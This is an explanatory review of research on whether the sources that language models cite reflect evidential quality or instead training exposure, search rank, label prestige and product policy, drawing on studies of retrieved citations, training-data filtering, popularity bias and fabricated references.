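# Do the sources language models cite reflect the quality of the evidence or how often the sources appear in training data?

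## How a language model comes to name a source

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on trillions of words of existing text, most of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their answers to factual questions often name a source, such as a journal article, a government report or a news site. Readers may take the source as a sign that the claim rests on good evidence, and they can be right, but the source could also appear because it was mentioned thousands of times in the training text, a search engine ranked it first, it carries a famous name, or the company's instructions steer the model towards certain sites.

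A language model can name a source from memory, which is a recalled reference, or cite a source that a search tool showed it, which is a retrieved citation. For example, a user might ask how much the planet would warm in the long run if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Climate scientists call this number the equilibrium climate sensitivity and have argued about it for decades, so there are hundreds of papers and thousands of web pages that the model could recall or retrieve.

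### The answer from memory

With search switched off, a language model has only its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. They contain no catalogue of papers. The model generates all text, including citations, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text.

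Suppose the answer gives a figure of about 3 °C and continues with "according to". In the training text, discussions of climate sensitivity often mention Steven Sherwood, who led a large assessment of the subject in 2020, so the surname "Sherwood" may get a high probability. Once the surname stands there, "et al." and "2020" become likely. Those tokens in turn raise the probability of the words of the title, and the title raises that of the journal, *Reviews of Geophysics*. Nothing in this procedure looks the paper up. If the training text contained the paper's details often enough, the pieces come out in the right combination. If it contained them rarely, each piece may be plausible while the whole belongs to no paper at all: a real surname, a likely title, a journal that does publish such work. The result is then a fabricated reference. (How often a model must meet a reference before it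 can reproduce it is a research question in its own right.)

No step of the calculation has a separate term for the strength of the paper's evidence. That strength can influence the calculation only through the text and later training that shaped the model's parameters. Scientists write more often about papers they find convincing, and the training text also includes their judgements that some studies are careful and others flawed. A model could in principle learn from those judgements as well as from how often a name appears, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

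### The answer with a search

When search is switched on, the model first decides whether to search or answer from memory. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The same question may therefore produce a reference recalled from memory in one product and a citation found by search in another.

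Next, the model turns the question into search queries. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 80 questions through its website, 20 times each, and recorded the network traffic. Under the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, no query matched the user's question word for word. The climate question might become "equilibrium climate sensitivity best estimate IPCC", where the model has added the name of the UN's climate panel. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, a study of commercial questions, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that 28% of ChatGPT's queries contained a brand that the user had not mentioned. The model's memory can therefore influence which sources it cites before the search has returned anything.

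The search tool then returns a list of pages, and the model cites some of them. Jiang and colleagues counted, on average, 1.45 queries, 23 candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a setting that works longer on each answer, wrote 11.8 queries, received 74 candidates and cited 7.8. Their count of cited pages includes supporting pages attached to a reference, which a user may not see listed separately. The candidates approximate what researchers call the choice set, which is all the sources a model could have cited for an answer.

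Chen and Koudas could examine the choice of sources more closely because the programming interface they used returns the candidates in ranked order. The model they tested, GPT-5.4 nano, is small, and all 22,315 pages it cited came from its own search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and only 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. On a standard measure of statistical fit, rank alone accounted for 26.8% of the choice among candidates, and adding the content of the pages raised this only to 32.5%. Some of the effect of rank comes simply from the order in which the sources appear. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in eight different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. The model behind Gemini showed no such difference.

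A model's memory also plays a part in which search results it cites. Chen and Koudas asked the models to recommend websites for each question without searching. At equal search rank, sites on ChatGPT's list had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. Sites on the list received 47% of its citations, compared with 25% when the researchers used the list for a different question. This is an association, and well-known sites may also be better. Still, the result means that a retrieved citation can't be treated as purely the product of the search engine.

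A single run of the climate question also would not show which page a product tends to select. Jiang and colleagues found that 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of their 20 runs.

### How a source gets into the training data

Training exposure is how often a source, or text that mentions it, appeared in a model's training data. This can differ from how often the source appears on the web, because web text goes through several stages of selection before training that favour some sources over others.

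Selection begins with the crawl. Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, has copied web pages into a free archive since 2008. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its staff and reports that more than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came from it. The archive is a sample. In August 2023 the organisation's database listed 25 billion addresses, and its director put the stopping point of a crawl at about three billion pages. To decide which ones to fetch, the crawler relies on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a web domain lies to all others in the network of links. Common Crawl gives the formula as

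H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every domain u other than v,

where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains. A domain with 1,000 others one link away and 10,000 others two links away would score 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000. The higher the score, the likelier the crawler is to visit the domain and the more of its pages it takes, although pages it has not fetched for a while get a bonus. The measure counts links without regard to their purpose. A link from a scientist who recommends a page adds as much as a link from one who ridicules it.

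A page on a central domain benefits from the whole domain's score, whatever the page's own merits. Common Crawl rarely keeps PDF files, the usual format for journal articles, so it will mostly capture text about the Sherwood assessment, such as abstract pages, news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, rather than the assessment itself. Some publishers, including the *New York Times*, block the crawler.

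Developers then cut the archive down. Most companies publish little about how they do this, but *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model, gives figures. The model's team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, documents of unusual length and text in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Where several sites carried nearly the same text with different headers, the team kept one copy.

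If developers remove duplicates as the Olmo team did, a page that the crawler fetched fifty times without change counts once. This weakens a popular argument among search marketers, which Stephen Burns, who works on web data at Common Crawl, relays in a 2026 post for the organization. They reason that crawlers visit central domains more often, so these domains appear more often in the archives and models train on them more. A central domain still gains by having more of its different pages in the archive. A famous paper will come up more often in the training data if fifty journalists write their own articles about it, but hardly more if fifty sites reprint the press release.

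After removing repetition, the Olmo team deliberately reintroduced some. They scored every web document with a text classifier and repeated the best-scoring text up to seven times; in their example, they discard the bottom 40%. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice for another model, with the stated aim of increasing exposure to "verified, high-value data". The Olmo classifier measures how closely a document resembles its training examples, which were mainly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so a clear and confident blog post can score well even if it gets climate sensitivity wrong.

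The proportions of the different collections also matter. Web pages make up 76% of the Olmo 3 mix, academic PDFs nearly 14% and Wikipedia 0.04%. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the proportions it expected to give the best results on a set of test tasks. This increased mathematical web pages to about four and a half times their original volume and reduced academic PDFs by about a sixth.

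One can write the result as a sum. For a source s,

exposure(s) = Σ mᵢ(s) × rᵢ, summed over all documents i in the original crawl,

where mᵢ(s) is the number of times document i mentions the source and rᵢ is the number of copies of that document in the final training data. Raw web frequency is the special case in which every rᵢ equals one. In practice rᵢ is zero for most documents and as high as seven for a favoured few. Only an open corpus, a training dataset that its makers have published, lets a researcher count the sum. For other models, researchers often fall back on a paper's citation count, the number of scholarly works that cite it, which is a stand-in for exposure and a loose one.

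### Existence, support and standing

People who ask whether a model's citations are "good" may be asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, or whether it is good evidence for the claim (its standing). Developers and researchers have made far more progress on the first two questions than on standing.

Evidential quality here means how strongly a source supports the claim it is cited for, judged by its methods, its review and its agreement with the rest of the evidence. It depends on the claim as well as the source. The Sherwood assessment is strong evidence on climate sensitivity because it weighs physical processes, the temperature record since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past against one another, but it would be poor evidence on the cost of solar panels. A real blog post that states "about 3 °C" supports the sentence that cites it, but gives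 almost no further reason to believe the figure. A single study that uses only the temperature record is stronger evidence than the blog post and weaker evidence than the assessment.

A language model can cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats nonexistent sources and unsupportive sources as separate errors, and notes that earlier benchmarks for research agents tested support without checking whether the cited addresses were real. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured both. They had 14 models act as "deep research agents", systems that run many searches and write a report with links, and gave them research questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted each claim and its citation from the reports and fetched the cited page. A language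 model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it backed the specific facts in the claim.

Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the cited page supported between 39% (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of claims. When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%.

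The support figures probably understate how often the cited pages back the claims. A claim scored zero if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the earlier sentences that had none of their own, including any the model may not have meant it to cover. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand. They call the measure factual accuracy, but a true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain the fact. Even so, the scoring is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

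These scores do not measure the standing of the sources. A report on climate sensitivity that copied every figure correctly from a lobby group's website would get full marks.

### Five explanations for the same citation

Suppose that a chatbot, asked about climate sensitivity, cites the Sherwood assessment. Evidential quality would explain the citation if the model, or the people and texts that shaped it, favoured the stronger evidence. Training exposure would explain it if the model cited the paper because its name appears so often in text on the subject. Search rank would explain it if the paper's page topped the search tool's results. The prestige of the source label would explain it if the journal's or authors' names determined the choice, regardless of what the text says. The last possible explanation is product policy, which covers everything a company decides about the product around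 the model, including when to search, which index to use, and which sites to favour or exclude. Amani and colleagues observed an effect of policy when they gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions published online as GPT-5.3-chat's. It then searched for 478 of the 1,000 prompts, down from 634 under its own instructions. The model itself had a larger effect, since GPT-5.3-chat searched for no more than 169 prompts under any of the instructions.

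All five explanations predict the same citation here, because their causes usually occur together. Scientists cite a convincing paper more often. Journalists and encyclopedia editors then write about it, which raises its exposure in training. Other sites link to its page, which can make the page more likely to be included in a crawl and returned by a search. Prestigious journals attract strong papers, which then carry the journal's name. Researchers also cite well-known papers because others have cited them, regardless of quality, a pattern that sociologists of science call the Matthew effect. Statisticians call such causes confounded, and a table showing that chatbots cite leading journals ten times as often as obscure ones would be compatible with all five explanations.

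Burns judges that genuine authority is "likely the primary factor" in why some websites are cited often, and that training exposure may contribute, but he does not test this ranking. Data from Chen and Koudas show how misleading such an untested judgment can be. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one, but within the same website they received 3% fewer, a statistically insignificant difference. The blocks were more common on sites that were cited often anyway, appearing on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Anyone studying citations in science could make the same mistake with peer review or a journal's impact factor.

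To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs cases in which they predict different citations, or an experiment that changes one cause and holds the others constant.

| Explanation | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|
| Evidential quality | Of two papers with equal exposure, equal rank and equally prestigious labels, the model cites the one with the stronger methods |
| Training exposure | Of two equally strong papers, the model cites the one that occurs more often in an open corpus; better still, two copies of a model, trained on data that differ only in how often a source occurs, cite differently |
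| Search rank | The same pages in a different order produce different citations, as with ChatGPT's model in the experiment by Chen and Koudas |
| Prestige of the label | The same text under a different name gets a different response (a label swap) |
| Product policy | The same model and question, with different company instructions or a different search index, produce different sources |

Papers that are famous but weak are especially useful test cases, because a model should cite them if its citations follow exposure but not if they follow quality. However, much of the text that made a discredited paper famous also explains what is wrong with it, so a model that avoids the paper may be repeating its critics' verdict without assessing its methods. That may be good enough for a reader who wants a sound source, but it would fail on a new paper that nobody has criticised yet.

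All of these comparisons require knowing which sources the model could have cited. If a chatbot cites a weak study of climate sensitivity after a search that returned only weak studies, the search is at fault. Researchers can often record the candidates when citations are retrieved, as Jiang and colleagues did. When a model recalls a reference instead, there is no such record, so researchers have to reconstruct the alternatives from the scientific literature.

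## References recalled from memory

In 2023, Petiska asked ChatGPT to write literature reviews in ten subfields of environmental science and examined the references. According to *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Petiska found that ChatGPT tended to cite older, highly cited publications from renowned journals. Petiska's title attributes this to the model "relying solely on Google Scholar's citation counts", but ChatGPT could have produced much the same list because those papers appeared often in its training data or because it favored strong studies.

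Later studies added a baseline, usually the references that human authors chose for the same text. Human authors also cite prominent papers more than obscure ones, so a model's reference list shows popularity bias only if it has a larger share of prominent papers than theirs.

### Models and human authors in the same place

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, collected 166 machine-learning papers that went online after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists. They gave GPT-4 the abstract and introduction of each paper, with the citations replaced by numbers, and asked it to suggest a reference for each number. The introductions contained 3,066 references, and the researchers repeated the task five times.

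About 64% of the suggestions matched an entry in Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers. The real suggestions had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the human authors' references. The gap persisted when the researchers compared papers from the same period, and when they controlled for title length, number of authors and place of publication. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias, although their training data may have included the 166 papers.

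GPT-4 usually found the relevant literature and then named one of the better-known papers in it. Around 17% of its suggestions appeared somewhere in the original paper. In the run that the researchers analysed as a network, more than half of the suggestions that were real papers did not appear in the original paper but had citation links to its references or to one another.

Newer models show the bias too. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) masked the citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language technology, all released after the training cutoffs of the six models they tested. They gave each model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading and the paper's title, and asked it to write the missing sentence with the same number of references. GPT-5.1's references were 3.6 times as highly cited as the human authors' references for the same type of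 citation. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 4.5 across the six models and was highest for DeepSeek-V3.2.

An older result suggested that the skew might fade as models grew. *Galactica* (2022), which describes a language model for science, reports that larger versions predicted citations more accurately and matched the real distribution of citations more closely. But the model's developers used a special marker to prompt for citations, and general-purpose chatbots may not have had comparable training.

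### Fabricated references and the famous papers that remain

All of these comparisons leave out fabricated references, because a paper that does not exist has no citation count. Leaving them out could by itself create a popularity bias. Suppose a model tries to name 100 famous papers and 100 obscure ones, and gets 90 of the famous ones and 30 of the obscure ones right. Once researchers discard the fabricated references, the list has three famous papers for every obscure one, even though the model tried to name equal numbers of each.

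Data from Algaba and colleagues suggest that something like this happens. Where GPT-4 fabricated a reference, the human author had tended to cite a little-known paper. Where it named a paper that the original also cited, the human reference was usually very well known. But the gap in median citations between GPT-4's references and the human ones shrank only from 1,326 to 1,257 when the researchers excluded the places where GPT-4 had fabricated a reference and compared each real suggestion with the human reference it replaced.

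*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by the same group, with a stronger control. The researchers took 10,000 papers from leading journals in fields from medicine to philosophy. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract and asked for as many references as the paper had. GPT-4o produced 274,497 references, of which 116,939 (about 43%) existed. The researchers consider this an underestimate because they matched titles conservatively.

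For each paper, they then compared GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited references in the human list. If a paper had 30 references and GPT-4o produced 13 real ones, they compared those with the 13 most-cited of the 30. If GPT-4o had attempted papers as well known as those on the human list, and discarding fabrications had removed only the most obscure, the remaining references would have been cited no more than those 13. GPT-4o's references still had a higher median citation count, so discarding fabrications can explain part of the bias but probably not all of it.

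The remaining bias is large. About 90% of GPT-4o's real references were among the top 10% most-cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the human authors' references. Only 8.8% appeared in the reference list of the paper in question, while 28.7% came up for more than one paper, so GPT-4o often repeated the same well-known works. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among its ten most frequent journals but not among the human authors' ten, which included *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*. The papers it named had also received more news coverage and social media mentions. This is consistent with GPT-4o citing papers that appear often in its training data, though journalists may also write more about good research.

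### Citation count and accurate recall

Other studies measure how accurately a model reproduces the details of a paper it names. Niimi reported one such experiment in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) and again, with more analysis, in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026). Both papers analyse the same 100 records, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

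Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 computer-science topics, in a fixed format with fields for author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. The prompt told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi checked every record by hand on Google Scholar. Of the 100 records, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper.

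In an example from marketing research, GPT-4.1 fabricated a reference that combined real details. Asked about RFM, a method of ranking customers, it cited a 2010 article by "Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B." and others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who wrote about the emotions that products evoke. "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a real article by other people, and the journal it named also exists.

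To measure how close a record came to the truth, Niimi used a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between the generated record and the real one. A value of 1 means that the program treats the two as equivalent. The scale is forgiving: a record with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages still scored 0.798. For 81 records of real papers, Niimi fitted a straight line to the similarity and the logarithm of the citation count:

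similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20 to the predicted similarity, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The correlation is 0.75, so the line accounts for 56% of the variation in similarity.

A straight line has no ceiling, so Niimi also fitted a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S and stays between 0 and 1. For this purpose the similarities were rescaled, with the worst record at 0 and the best at 1:

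rescaled similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln(citations)))

The curve reaches its midpoint where the exponent is zero, at ln(citations) = 4.51, or about 90 citations. The first paper rounded this to "roughly 100". Niimi interprets the midpoint as where the model begins to shift from composing a plausible reference to recalling a stored one.

For a hypothetical paper with 20 citations, the line predicts a similarity of 0.39 and the curve predicts a rescaled value of 0.31, so GPT-4.1 would probably get much of the record wrong. "An Image is Worth 16x16 Words", which introduced an influential image-recognition model, has 75,567 citations. For this paper, the line predicts 1.12, which is impossible, and the curve predicts 0.97. The record GPT-4.1 actually produced scored 0.999 and included all twelve authors.

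The curve rises gradually, with no jump at 90 citations. It gives 0.24 for a paper with 10 citations, 0.50 at 90 and 0.80 at 1,248. Niimi's second threshold is 1,248 citations, the "saturation" point beyond which the model supposedly recalls records almost word for word. Niimi saw a cluster of records with similarities close to 1 and used the lowest citation count among them as this threshold, rather than deriving it from the curve.

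Several of Niimi's own examples contradict the idea of saturation. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong first author for a paper with 3,143 citations, and the wrong journal, year and last author for one with 12,218. For a paper with 19,612 citations by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, on a method of generating images, the model added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Goodfellow's group had published two papers with nearly identical titles, and several surveys use similar wording. The model may have blended these titles, since a paper's fame helps recall less when other famous papers have similar titles.

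Citation count was also a better guide to some details than to others. Among the 68 partly correct records, Niimi calculated how strongly it correlated with getting each field right:

| Field | Correlation with the logarithm of citation count |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right for papers with fairly few citations, but it almost never got the full list of co-authors or the journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in ordinary prose, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that the effect of exposure depends on how often a particular string of words occurs.

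The four errors that Niimi prints in full all give the year as 2023, which is also the year in the prompt's example record. The real papers date from 2020 to 2022. GPT-4.1 may have copied the example, or chosen a late date because the prompt specified recent work. Either explanation of the result for the year would be simpler than Niimi's suggestion that the model guesses a year when research on the topic was active.

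Niimi's comparison of more-cited and less-cited records is also weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 2, records above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 for accuracy, and those below it averaged 0.725. But the lower group presumably includes all 17 fabrications, since they have no citations. Without them, its average would rise to about 1.09 and most of the difference would disappear. The correlation of 0.75 is better evidence because it excludes the fabrications.

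### The audit of ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put similar questions to ten models and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The median citation count of the confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with 50 to 100 for the four fields as a whole. Between 77.3% and 91.8% of the confirmed references were open access (free to read), compared with 50 to 55% of published research.

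These contrasts are weak evidence of bias, because one version of the prompt was a request for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic and the other was a request for "the most significant recent advances". A librarian who answered either request well would also return papers with far more citations than the median. Naser cites no source for the field medians or the open-access baseline.

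It is also unclear how much of the data comes from memory. Models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for influential work, yet the rate for the whole dataset is 42%, which is lower than any mix of those two rates could be. The totals therefore seem to include references that models picked from supplied lists in another part of the experiment, and the median citation counts may include them too.

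Naser's open-access result is weak evidence that exposure in training affects which papers models cite. Free access affects a paper's chance of entering a training dataset and has no necessary connection with the strength of its evidence, so a large excess of open papers would point towards exposure. But a quarter of Naser's topics came from artificial intelligence, where researchers routinely post their papers online, so the average for all published research is the wrong comparison for those topics.

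Naser's main fabrication rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but they depend heavily on how strictly the program matched references to real papers. Under a looser rule, they range from 9.3% to 23.8%. The looser rule is probably more accurate, since a second model with web search judged 71 of 75 borderline matches to be real. Under the strict rule, models fabricated 41.8% of references on climate and the environment, 26.6% on artificial intelligence and 50.1% on structural engineering. Naser suggests that models fabricate fewer references in fields where the training data contains more of the literature.

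GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fabricated the fewest references, and their confirmed references were the most famous. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated many more and named less famous papers. This suggests that discarding fabrications is not the only source of the bias, because the models that lost the most references would then be left with the most famous ones. The two GPT-5 models also gave fewer references per answer, so they may have avoided errors by keeping to papers they could reproduce reliably. If so, a developer who trains a model to fabricate less might unintentionally increase its popularity bias.

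Users can detect many fabricated references by asking more than one model. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% were real, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three produced. Such agreement is good evidence that a paper exists but much weaker evidence that it is sound, because models trained on overlapping web text can all cite the same famous, flawed study.

### The people behind the papers

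When a model's references differ from a human author's, the author's are not necessarily better, because people do not choose references on merit alone. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers linked by joint publications. Human authors often cited people close to them in this network, especially to support a claim, while the models cited more distant researchers. Algaba and colleagues found fewer self-citations in GPT-4o's reference lists than in the human ones.

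Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM to recommend papers and scholars in four areas of artificial intelligence. They found no evidence that the models disproportionately recommended men, white scholars or people from developed countries. A model that favours famous papers therefore does not necessarily add to every other inequality in science.

Their results on citation counts depend heavily on the baseline. According to the abstract, the models tended to recommend more highly cited papers, but in the results the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the comparison list. The researchers had compiled that list by sorting papers by citation count, and almost any selection would have fewer citations on average than the most-cited papers in a field. They also treated any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false.

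Findings on team size conflict as well. GPT-4o's real references mostly had one to three authors, compared with two to six for the human authors' references. Liu and colleagues also found a preference for small teams, but Tian and colleagues report a tendency towards larger ones. Algaba and colleagues note that longer strings are harder to learn and reproduce without error, so references with short author lists and short titles may pass the existence check more often, regardless of the work's quality.

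### From recall to choice

To cite a paper correctly from memory, a model has to start naming that particular paper and then get its details right. Niimi measured only the second step. GPT-4.1 may get a famous paper's details exactly right whether or not it had a good reason to name that paper. Algaba and colleagues measured the combined result of both steps, and their control for fabrications suggests that the first step also favours famous papers, though no one has yet observed that step directly.

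None of these researchers has counted how often a paper occurred in the training data, which would require an open corpus. They use citation counts instead, and Algaba and colleagues offer training frequency only as "one plausible hypothesis" for the bias. Niimi treats the correlation between citation count and accuracy as proof that citation count is a reliable proxy for exposure, but the correlation cannot prove this because the exposure is unknown. Niimi also collected the counts in October 2025, sixteen months after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, so they include citations that the model cannot have learned from.

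Citation count is also loosely connected with quality, and none of these studies graded the evidence in the papers their models named. Liu and colleagues sorted the human authors' citations by purpose, using a language model that agreed moderately well with three human annotators. They found that 21% of the citations supported a claim or an approach, 19% pointed to rival methods, contradictory findings or results that the authors wanted to beat, and 60% gave background. All three kinds add equally to a paper's citation count. Works cited in support did have more citations on average than works cited for contrast (583 against 322), but they were also older and had had more time to collect them.

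There is still good evidence that language models are more biased toward popular papers than human authors are. The bias appears in several models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, with two different ways of hiding the original references, and in fields well outside computer science. Only one small experiment links citation count to accurate recall, but its result fits the pattern of GPT-4's fabrications. Together, these findings suggest that a model can reliably name a paper from memory only if the paper is fairly well known, whether the research is strong or weak.

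A model answering the climate sensitivity question from memory would therefore rarely mention a new estimate with 20 citations, however good its methods. The estimate's absence would not be evidence against it. A famous paper might well appear because of its quality, but it would also be likely to appear if quality played no part.

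## What training on conflicting sources teaches a model

Researchers can measure exposure directly in the published training text of the Olmo models instead of relying on citation counts. Several groups have done this for names and simple facts, but not for papers. Their counts indicate how much a model's answers depend on repetition. Other researchers have trained models on sources that contradict one another to test whether a model can also learn which sources tend to be right.

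### Names and facts counted in an open corpus

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared how often a name occurred in the training data, how much public interest it attracted, and how popular a model judged it to be. They used two Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train both. They drew 5,000 random entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, for each of five types: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. After using GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, they counted every occurrence of each name and its remaining aliases. They kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names of each type, 2,000 in all.

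They measured public interest by visits to each name's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024. They asked the models to score each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and to pick the more popular of two names, then converted these choices into a ranking. The table gives the rank correlation of exposure with page views and with the rankings from these choices, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

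| Compared with exposure | All names | Least frequent names | Most frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Pairwise ranking, 7 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise ranking, 32 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations do not establish this, because none compares the judgments with page views. For people, exposure has a correlation of 0.82 with page views and 0.84 with the larger model's ranking. Given those two figures, the correlation between the ranking and page views could be anywhere from about 0.37 to nearly 1.

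The rare names provide better evidence. Among them, page views have hardly any relation to exposure, but the models' rankings are still weakly related to it. The figures for all 2,000 names look stronger partly because the researchers left out the middle of the range, which makes almost any two measures of fame agree better.

Even if the conclusion is right, picking the more frequent name is a sensible answer to a question about popularity. The experiment suggests that models retain a fairly accurate record of how often names appeared in their training data, which could affect their other answers. It did not test whether the models also treat frequent names as more reliable.

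Frequency also affects which facts a model can recall. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an earlier Olmo model on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They estimated how often a fact appeared by counting the training documents that contained both of its parts, here "France" and "Paris". Near the end of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. These probabilities are presumably for groups of facts with similar frequencies, because the model either recalls a single fact or doesn't. Group averages tend to correlate more closely than individual cases.

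Frequency was less useful for predicting whether the model would recall an individual fact. In English, the best cutoff, 108 documents, correctly classified 82% of the facts as recalled or not recalled. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would have been nearly as accurate. In languages such as Catalan, the model also recalled some facts that were rare in that language's training text, mostly because the same facts were common in English.

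All of these facts were true, and well-documented facts may differ from obscure ones in ways other than frequency. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) held the truth constant by testing Olmo models on pairs of logically equivalent statements. For example, the models were asked whether Diego Maradona, the footballer, has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. "Diego Maradona" is much more common in the training text. Across thousands of facts about siblings, spouses, twin towns and shared borders, the models recognised more facts when the more common name came first. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

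The evidence for a fact is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why a model recalls the fact more easily in one direction than in the other. If references behave the same way, a model may recall a little-known paper when given its famous author more easily than it recalls the author when given the paper.

### Sources that differ in reliability

In principle, a model could learn more than how often something appears in its training text. It would predict text better if it also learned which websites' claims usually agree with the rest of that text and which usually contradict it. Two early experiments tested whether models learn this.

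In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained an open model with 2.8 billion parameters on text that gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The first stage of training included questions and answers about xyz, such as xyz's occupation (queen). It also included separate definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" represents a random string used as a source's name.

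The experiment used two such strings, or tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always named the person the answers fitted, and definitions with the unreliable tag always named someone else. Both tags were meaningless before training, and each introduced the same number of people, so the model could not prefer one merely because it was more common.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, again with the two tags but without any questions or answers that could confirm or contradict the definitions. They then asked it about these aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition carried. The model answered correctly more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small for questions like those in training and larger when the researchers asked directly for the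 name behind an alias. It persisted over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases.

The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag in the second. They also found a partial explanation. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. After some training, the adjustments from definitions with the reliable tag were closer in direction to those from the matching questions than the adjustments from definitions with the unreliable tag were. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also improves the model's answers to the questions more.

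Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less dependable. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed a wrong definition with the reliable tag more readily than a right one with the unreliable tag. The training data included questions and answers that contradicted the wrong definition, so the source's record had begun to outweigh the evidence on the individual claim.

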